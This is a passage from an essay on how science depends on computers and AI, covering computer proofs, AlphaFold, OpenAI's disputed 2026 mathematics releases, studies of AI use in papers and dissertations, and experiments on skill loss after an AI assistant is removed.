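The spheres have radius 1, so each takes up $1/r^3$ of the volume of a ball of radius $r$. Dividing the bound on the number of spheres by $r^3$ gives a density of at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, and $c/r$ approaches zero as the ball grows. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that this is Kepler's claim, without reading any of the proof. The team checked part of the proof in a different program, Isabelle, and brought its conclusion into the main proof as an assumption, so people also had to check by eye that the two statements matched.

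Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and experts do get them wrong. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of mathematical problems written in Lean, includes a request for contributors to report and fix incorrect formalisations.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. That shape is a physical fact that biologists have to measure, so they have no equivalent of a proof checker. Measuring it by methods such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein can take months or years. Laboratories have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank since 1971.

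DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and described it in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 known protein structures, then trained it further on the program's most confident predictions for some 350,000 other proteins. Given a chain of amino acids, AlphaFold looks up related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together in evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines such clues with what it learned from the known structures to predict a position for each atom except hydrogen, which it adds afterwards. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

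Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's was 2.8 ångströms. The result quickly persuaded most biologists, because nobody could have tuned a program to answers that were still secret. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

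Biologists also checked predictions against their own data. Andrei Lupas, one of the CASP assessors, had spent about ten years trying to work out a protein's shape from X-ray measurements. The detector records how bright each spot is but loses other information needed to reconstruct the molecule, and a good enough guess at the shape can make up for this. His group used AlphaFold's prediction to work out the structure in half an hour. A badly wrong prediction would not have fitted the measurements, so using the prediction also tested it.

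The public database has held more than 200 million predictions since 2022, over a thousand times the number of structures AlphaFold was trained on. Nobody will test most of them in a laboratory, so users rely on the confidence scores. Terwilliger and colleagues examined how far these scores can be trusted in a 2024 paper, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. The predictions typically differed from the experimental structures by 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. About a tenth of the parts with the highest confidence scores were still wrong by enough to matter for work such as drug design.

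Laboratories therefore still determine structures when details matter. They also study much that AlphaFold 2 wasn't built to predict, including how a protein moves, how a mutation affects it, and how its shape changes when a drug binds. In Ratti's terms, biologists can track AlphaFold, because they have a standard that it meets, but they cannot trace how it arrived at a particular shape. They can also keep using it whatever DeepMind does, since the company published the program and other groups have built their own versions. AlphaFold 3, however, came with stricter terms of access.

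### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

In the first three cases, people designed the method and a computer carried it out. In 2026, OpenAI's models began to find the arguments themselves, faster than mathematicians could read them.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model generated the arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean could not have revealed this, because it has no record of who had an idea first.

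On 8 September OpenAI claimed a much more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who can show whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so under these equations. OpenAI's proof concludes that the motion doesn't always stay smooth, and that the equations can break down after a finite time. The company had begun training the model on 28 August. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof took another 17.

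The largest release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but two of the best-known were exceptions. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and people edited that manuscript to make it readable. The other proves the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects.

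About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, around 156 have a formal proof and 216 don't. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a formal proof "could have issues" and has promised to correct them and add more formal proofs.

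On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Proof checkers are very good at catching wrong signs, but only in formalised arguments. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the unformalised proofs to contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

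Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company claimed three more results on 26 October but released only two: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five physicists is to decide what happens to that proof, but first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Other mathematicians cannot check the claim until the proof is released.

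### A Lean proof that doesn't match the paper

Mathematicians had particular reason to trust the Navier–Stokes proof because it came with a Lean proof as well as a paper. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. His team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

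The theorem may well be correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians are reading the paper rather than the code, and where the two differ, the computer has checked only the argument in the code.

Hansen also argues that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean, because the prose is ambiguous. He measures the difficulty by how many nested limits a procedure must take to reach the right answer. Deciding whether a computer program will ever stop takes one limit. You can run the program and answer "no" until it stops, then "yes". Your answer will eventually be right and stay right, although you may never know that it's final. Hansen argues that no finite number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose.

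This result covers every text that anyone could write, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. A careful author can also remove an ambiguity when a reader asks about it. The discrepancy in the Navier–Stokes proof matters more for judging the 2026 releases, because OpenAI had every reason to get that proof right.

### The dispute over the releases

Many mathematicians were already worried. A group that met at a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden spent months drafting the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The drafters' relations to AI were "extremely varied", according to the blog Silicon Reckoner. The declaration accepts AI as a useful tool, but calls for researchers to disclose how they use it and holds mathematicians responsible for whether their work is correct and original.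 The IMA's press release, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, asks what happens when a proof comes from a company's model that academic researchers can't access. By late July, the declaration's *Signatories* page had 4,443 names.

OpenAI replied in its August release that it respects these concerns, and that crediting a person with a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. The reply answers the question of credit but doesn't give researchers access to the model.

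The Navier–Stokes announcement made the dispute much angrier. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic but was doing this research in his spare time. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about their work, and that it twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author of a paper. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Infobae also reports an allegation that OpenAI accessed the pair's data, which the company denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

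Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that the details of the quarrel matter less than the norm against racing to finish other people's promising early results. This norm lets mathematicians discuss such results openly. If a company with 10,000 agents doesn't follow it, mathematicians will have to keep their work secret.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract human understanding from the new proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Heidari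 and Mohseni would classify such a result as verified but not yet understood.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, AGMAI, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI has said they won't advise it on how fast to proceed.

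The group asked AI companies to publish details such as their prompts and computing time. OpenAI published an average computing time, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and figures on how many problems it had attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it did not publish its prompts or the time spent on each problem. Engadget also writes that the group confirmed the results, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group says its involvement is not validation.

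Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. He considers it unverified that a single agent solved most of the problems from a single prompt until other people can use the model and repeat the result. Some of the questions are very specialised or go against what experts believed, and other mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model came up with these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked.

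The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. OpenAI says it is working to release the model and will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results.

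### Control in the four cases

| | Setting the goal | Checking the result | Stopping or replacing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Appel and Haken | Other people's programs at first, then a proof checker | Other mathematicians wrote their own programs |
| Kepler conjecture | Hales | Twelve referees, incompletely, then a proof checker | The same |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind chose the task, and biologists choose the proteins | Laboratories, for the proteins they measure | Users can run their own copies or other groups' versions |
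| OpenAI's 2026 results | OpenAI, and possibly the model for some questions | Proof checkers for about 42% of main results, human readers for the rest | Only OpenAI, until it releases the model |

The first three cases depended on computers about equally, since nobody could have done the machine's part by hand. The fields did not lose control as a result. Mathematicians could check more of the proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 than in 1976 because they could see the method and improve on it. Biologists cannot follow how AlphaFold reaches its predictions, but they can compare those predictions with independent measurements.

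In the fourth case, mathematicians have kept much of their ability to check results but little other control. If a result comes with a Lean proof, they can run the proof on their own computers without trusting OpenAI. But they can't choose which problems the model works on, repeat its work, or find out what it got wrong. These limits come more from the company than from AI, and some would end if OpenAI released the model. The Yang–Mills proof shows that the company can also keep mathematicians from checking a result.

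These four striking cases don't represent ordinary papers, and it is hard to know what would have happened without computers. After the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had much less to gain from finding a proof by hand, so the lack of one doesn't show that they couldn't have found it. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions with a short proof that barely needs a computer, although nobody has made her method work in three dimensions.

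Mathematicians might have solved the Navier–Stokes problem fairly soon without OpenAI's model. Martin Hairer, another of the Fields medallists who signed the statement, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium Problem to be the next one solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind OpenAI with far fewer resources. It is less clear that mathematicians would have solved it soon without AI, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used a language model, and Buckmaster had planned to announce that this was the most important thing about their work.

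## What researchers say about their reliance, and what their publications show

One can find out how much ordinary scientists rely on computers and AI by asking them or by looking for traces of the tools in their publications.

### What "not practical without software" means

The best-known survey figures date from 2014, long before language models were common. In *It's impossible to conduct research without software*, Hettrick (2014) reported that 92% of 417 researchers surveyed at 15 research-intensive UK universities used research software, and 69% said that "It would not be practical to conduct my work without software". In *UK Research Software Survey 2014*, Hettrick, Antonioletti and colleagues (2014) defined research software as anything that generates, processes or analyses results intended for publication. A few lines of a researcher's own code counted, but word processors and web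 searches didn't.

The survey team invited 1,000 randomly selected people at each university, so fewer than 3% replied. If the 417 were a random sample of researchers, the 69% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But people who care about software are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The true share could be anywhere from 2%, if everyone who ignored the invitation could have worked without software, to 99%, if none of them could. Both extremes are implausible, but collecting more replies from the same kind of people would not have narrowed the range much.

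The survey's wording matters as much as its sample. "Not practical" comes close to dependence, since it implies that stopping would be very difficult, but each respondent decides how difficult. "My work" refers to people's current projects, and many chose those projects because software made them feasible. An astronomer who lost her image-comparison program would have to drop her survey of exploding stars, though she might find another way to do astronomy. The answers therefore don't support Hettrick's claim that 7 out of 10 researchers would be "out of a job" without software.

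The figure probably overstates dependence on any particular program. Respondents named 566 packages, and only 20% of respondents used the most popular one, Matlab. Someone who can't work without software may still be able to move from Matlab to R in a few months. The figure could also be too low in other ways. A biologist may not count the program inside a laboratory instrument as software she uses, and a historian may find all his sources through search engines, which the definition excludes.

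A later American study, *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, published in PeerJ Computer Science, restates the British result as more than 60% being "unable to continue working" if their software stopped functioning. The respondents said nothing that strong. The American survey covered how people develop research software and what training, funding and institutional support they get. The paper also summarises a 2017 survey of 209 US postdoctoral researchers, of whom 95% used research software and 54% had no training in developing it. In the British survey, 56% of respondents wrote their own software, and 21% of those had no training. These numbers are more worrying for control than the 92%, because someone who writes a program without knowing how to test it may be unable to tell when its results are wrong.

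Another measure of dependence is the cost of replacing the tool. The PeerJ paper cites an estimate that recreating AstroPy, a collection of programs that astronomers share, would cost about $8.5 million. Astronomers would struggle to work without it in the short term, but a determined funder could pay to replace it.

### What researchers say about AI

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) describes a study in which 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud while they worked, whereas surveys about AI usually ask for general impressions. Each researcher began with a paper close to their own field and used Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise papers and answer questions about them. By the end they had to write research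 questions for a possible new study, so the sessions covered the stage at which scientists set their goals.

The tools' confident tone made it harder for participants to tell which answers most needed checking. Participants also had trouble tracing statements to their sources, and their trust in the tools broke down easily. They invented ways to compensate, and Gautam and Choi conclude that AI often added mental work. Many participants had learned to do research before these tools were widely available. A student who has always used them might check less, because she has less to compare the answers with. A study of fifteen people can show what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

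Some experienced researchers describe AI as a replacement for their students. In The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a computer security researcher estimates that AI helped him do in six weeks work that would have taken a doctoral student he supervised at least a year. He developed the mathematics in conversation with ChatGPT, had Claude Code translate it for a proof checker, and checked the definitions and programs himself. By his own account, he learned as much as he would have with a student, but a student lost the chance to learn by doing the work. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) reports similar conversations with scientists, one of whom warns against using AI systems as "proxy graduate students".

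If AI were already commonly replacing research assistants, papers should thank fewer of them. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) checked all 11,718 working papers issued from 2018 to October 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US economics organisation. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. When he used only 2018 and 2019 as the baseline, the fall was 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is borderline statistically significant. The share of papers stating that their authors had used AI rose from zero to about one in twenty.

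AI probably didn't cause much of the fall. Outside the small series on statistical methods, the fields with fewer thanks were not the ones with more disclosed AI use. In the methods series, 2 of the 28 papers issued in 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 disclosed AI use, but Wallsten singled out this series only after looking at all the series. Acknowledgements also reflect customs about whom to thank, and they appear long after the work. Disclosing AI use is a newer custom, which Wallsten followed by stating that Claude had carried out the study under his direction.

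### AI-written text in doctoral dissertations

Disclosures greatly understate AI use, at least among doctoral students. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. They found AI-written text in 29% of the 2026 dissertations, but fewer than 5% of all that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if every disclosure came from a student with AI-written text, at least four in five such students did not disclose it. Many of them may have broken no rule, since the researchers found few universities with a policy that explicitly covered dissertation research.

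To detect AI writing, Gross and colleagues ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human or AI-written. They also ran it on a random sample of complete dissertations, spread over fields and years, and confirmed that the abstract is a good guide to the rest. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name the two error rates that matter for such a program. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-written texts it misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. If $p$ is the true share of AI-written texts, the program will flag

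$$q = p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

Almost any abstract flagged as AI-written from the years before ChatGPT must be a false positive. The researchers found no AI writing before 2023, so the false positive rate must be close to zero, at least for the way students wrote then. If the program misses some AI-written abstracts, the true share is higher than the measured one. If it misses a tenth of them, the true share for 2026 is about 33%.

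The share rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In mathematics and computer science it was 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so most of these students had used AI to do more than correct a few sentences. But a detector can't show whether a student worked out every claim and delegated only the wording, or also delegated part of the argument by asking the model what to claim.

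Gross and colleagues think the difference may be smaller than it looks, because people often find errors in their logic or methods when they try to write them down. They compared graduates of the same programme and year, and found that those with AI-written text were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among graduates who had also done their first degree in the US, those with AI-written text were 17% less likely to work in academia.

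This could mean that AI users learned less, or that students who already planned to leave academia put less effort into writing. Gross raises the second possibility, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI harmed anyone's abilities. Use was also more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, many of whom had an obvious reason to want help with wording. Finding out whether AI users lost skills would take an experiment that removes the tool.

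### More papers, and prose that says less about quality

Published scientists who use language models to write appear to produce many more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They learned to recognise AI writing by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing its words with those in the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that looked AI-assisted, and compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted.

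Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and 60% on the social science archive SSRN. The gain was largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. It was between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern is consistent with the models mainly saving people the effort of writing in a second language.

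Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models caused the increase. Someone writing several papers at once is more likely to try a language model, and has more papers in which a detector could find signs of its use. In both cases, the burst of work would come before the apparent adoption.

Their other main result concerns how well one can judge a paper by its prose. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which scores text as easier to read when sentences and words are shorter:

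$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 showed the same pattern. Writing complex prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, but researchers can now produce it with AI without either.

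Authors with weak results may have been the keenest to use language models to make them sound better, so the result doesn't show that the models made anyone's research worse. Reviewers were not simply fooled, since they gave these papers low marks. They could still check the work, but they had lost a quick way of deciding which papers deserved a close look, just as the number of papers was rising. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will judge papers by the author's reputation and university instead. They also suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could look for flaws in methods, which would mean delegating part of the checking as well.

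Writing style keeps changing, which complicates studies like these. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 common words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, the use of 796 of them, such as "underscore", rose significantly, while 199 plain words such as "good" declined. "Delve", a notorious sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The researchers also found that the share of scientific terms in papers' vocabulary kept growing, and take this as evidence that AI hasn't diluted scientific writing. That evidence is weak given the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, because a paper can sound scientific but have little substance.

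### Successful scientists and narrower topics

Using AI as a research method is more likely to affect what scientists study than using it for writing, which is its most visible use. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined the use of AI as a research method across 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to separate the use of AI from its invention.

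There were too many papers to read, so the researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. The first examples came from well-known AI journals and conferences. The researchers then used the model to find more publications that specialised in AI, and trained it again on papers from those. Human experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It wrongly classified a geology paper as AI research, for example, apparently because of words such as "deep".

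The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The definition of AI is broad, covering both deep learning and principal component analysis, a statistical method that scientists used for decades without worrying about losing control to it. The count also misses papers whose authors used a language model without mentioning it.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project (measured by when they were first the last-named author of a paper), compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other papers.

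To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random, found the centre $c$ of their points $p_i$, and measured the distance to the farthest one:

$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

They call this the knowledge extent. In 1,000 such draws for AI papers and 1,000 for other papers in each field, the typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The farthest paper alone determines the extent, so a few odd papers could distort it, but a second measure that uses the whole distribution also showed AI papers to be more concentrated.

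They also examined whether papers that cite the same work cite one another. They measured engagement as the share of possible pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten papers form 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs include a citation, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research than among papers that cited other research. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular subject, sometimes on nearly the same question, without reading each other.

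### Whether the tools steer the choice of questions

According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but the 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper published over the same years. It doesn't show that anyone stopped studying a topic. There are also at least three ways to explain this difference and the career gains without assuming that AI has influenced scientists' choice of questions.

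Scientists may choose topics that have plenty of data, and Hao and colleagues largely agree. They found that the more often a topic's papers mentioned words such as "data" and "dataset", the larger its share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the era of early machine learning, 0.36 in the era of deep learning and 0.43 since 2023. Even the last figure corresponds to only about 18% of the variation between topics. A topic's funding and the earlier impact of its papers had almost no correlation with AI use. When they sorted topics into ten groups by how much data they had, AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers within every group, so data can't explain all of the narrowing. The word count is a crude measure, however, because AI papers are likely to mention datasets anyway.

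Ambitious scientists may adopt AI first, which would explain why adopters do so well. The study's method of classifying scientists would also make AI appear to raise productivity even if it had no effect. It counts scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. If a random 0.75% of papers were AI papers, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as a user, compared with 1.5% for someone with two papers.

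Hao and colleagues dealt with this by matching 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had done equally well until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations and published 10% more papers. The researchers conclude that AI itself contributed to the difference. It may have, but two people with the same record after three years can still differ in ambition, funding or supervisor. The 10% advantage in papers is also far smaller than the threefold difference in the headline, most of which seems to reflect who adopts AI and how the study counts them.

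Researchers can also narrow a field by crowding into a fashionable subject, without AI tools directing them there. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much pairs of papers differ in their technical terms. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 for papers that use the same terms equally often and 1 for papers with no terms in common. If two papers each use two terms equally often and have one term in common, the distance is about 0.71. In physics and mathematics, the average distance barely changed between 2015 and 2025. In computer science, it fell steadily from 2015, years before ChatGPT, as more researchers turned to deep learning and later generative AI.

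In the health and life sciences, the average distance between papers fell faster after 2022, largely because more papers included standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals increasingly require. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared, leaving less evidence that language models were making research more uniform.

A different set of shared phrases could also be a problem for Hao and colleagues. Their model identifies AI papers by terms such as "neural network" in their titles and abstracts, and papers that share such terms will tend to lie closer together even if their subjects have nothing else in common. Any group of papers chosen for a shared method might therefore look narrow. Comparing AI papers with papers that all use electron microscopes, for example, would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

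The two studies are compatible. If only 0.75% of papers use AI, fewer than one pair of papers in 10,000 consists of two that use AI, so a cluster of such papers would hardly affect the average for a whole field. Even if 10% of papers used AI, only one pair in 100 would consist of two that do. Science as a whole can stay diverse for a long time while the part that uses AI concentrates on fewer topics.

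Other evidence points towards more variety. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting language models, authors were 12% more likely to cite books, and cited papers that were slightly newer and less well known. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel papers and more citations, though the benefits depend on how scientists adopt it. This is also compatible with a narrowing of topics, since a hundred papers can each contain something new and all be about the same protein.

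AI papers probably cluster where data are plentiful, but there is little sign so far that this has narrowed science as a whole. The clustering might still be a mild form of steering. Suppose a geologist is choosing between a question with a huge dataset and a question she finds more important, for which hardly any data exist. Each would once have taken her five years, but with AI the first now takes one. If she picks the first because it is faster, AI has influenced her choice, though she has still made it herself. Microscopes and telescopes influenced earlier scientists in the same way. Hao and colleagues worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena will be neglected, because data on them are necessarily scarce. The geologist is also under pressure from the people who will judge her by her papers and citations, and they could decide to judge her differently.

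### What the records would look like if people had kept control

Scientists' papers could have become narrower even if they had kept complete control over their questions. People in full control of their work often choose problems they can now solve over problems they can't, and a new method makes many similar problems solvable at once. With that control, one would expect researchers to move on as those problems ran out or became dull. Topics with little data would lose researchers only if the field had come to think them less important, and funders who disagreed could attract people back.

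The flat lines for physics and mathematics don't prove that people are in control, either. If every physicist got a different research question from a language model, the papers would be as varied as before. The text of a paper seldom shows where its question came from. Authors could disclose this, but the dissertations suggest that most people don't even disclose using a model to write.

Grant applications would be better evidence, because scientists have to state their questions in them before doing the work. Researchers could compare the applications of people who later adopted AI with the papers that resulted, and do the same for similar people who didn't adopt it. If adopters more often switched from a question they had called important to one with a bigger dataset, the tool probably contributed. Researchers would still need to ask the scientists whether they had changed their minds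 about the original question or given up on it. The comparison will also become less useful as more people use AI to write the applications.

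## Experiments that take the tool away

Researchers can find out whether using a tool changes people's own abilities by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without it, then testing everyone without it. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally talented and ambitious, whereas scientists who choose to adopt AI may differ in these ways from those who don't.

People usually do worse as soon as they lose a tool, but this drop mixes two things. Suppose they solve $H = 90$ problems out of 100 with help and $U = 60$ once the help has gone, while people who never had help solve $N = 70$. Then

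$$H - U = (H - N) + (N - U)$$

Of the 30 problems in the drop, 20 had been solved only because of the help. Losing these is the immediate effect of losing the help, as it would be for anyone whose calculator breaks. The other 10 are problems that former users fail to solve although other people can, and only these reflect a loss of skill.

Skill loss in this sense includes both forgetting how to do something and never learning it because the tool did the work that would have been practice. Students and junior programmers mostly risk not learning, while doctors with decades of experience risk only forgetting.

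### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the US, recruited online.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems, some as hard as $(5/6 - 1/4) \times (3/5 + 1/10)$. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model every solution beforehand, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

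The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The table gives the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Relative loss | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
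| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 23% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions again | 585 | 71% | 77% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 15% | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably larger than the real one. To ensure everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people who couldn't do fractions passed this test easily if they had the AI. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If everyone removed would have failed all three final problems, the two full groups would have scored almost the same, 54% without AI and 55% with it.

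Liu and colleagues noticed the problem, so in the second experiment they used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions that participants had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away before the final problems. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

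The reading experiment also had a test beforehand and a sidebar for both groups. Those who had used AI for five questions then solved 76% of the next three, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped 8% of the questions, while the others skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage that quickly.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of each gap comes from people giving up. Even if everyone would have solved the problems they skipped, about half of the gap would remain in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation. People who had just lost the tool without warning may also have been annoyed, and they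 had little reason to carry on.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked members of the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, and not using it can't explain why they did better than the control group, which didn't use one either. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the short test beforehand showed no significant difference between the groups. The people who asked for hints may have been too, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless and asking for answers is not.

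The AI group used the assistant for 10 to 15 minutes at most and started the final problems immediately afterward. The effect might fade within an hour or build up over years, and these experiments can't show which.

### Learning something new with an assistant

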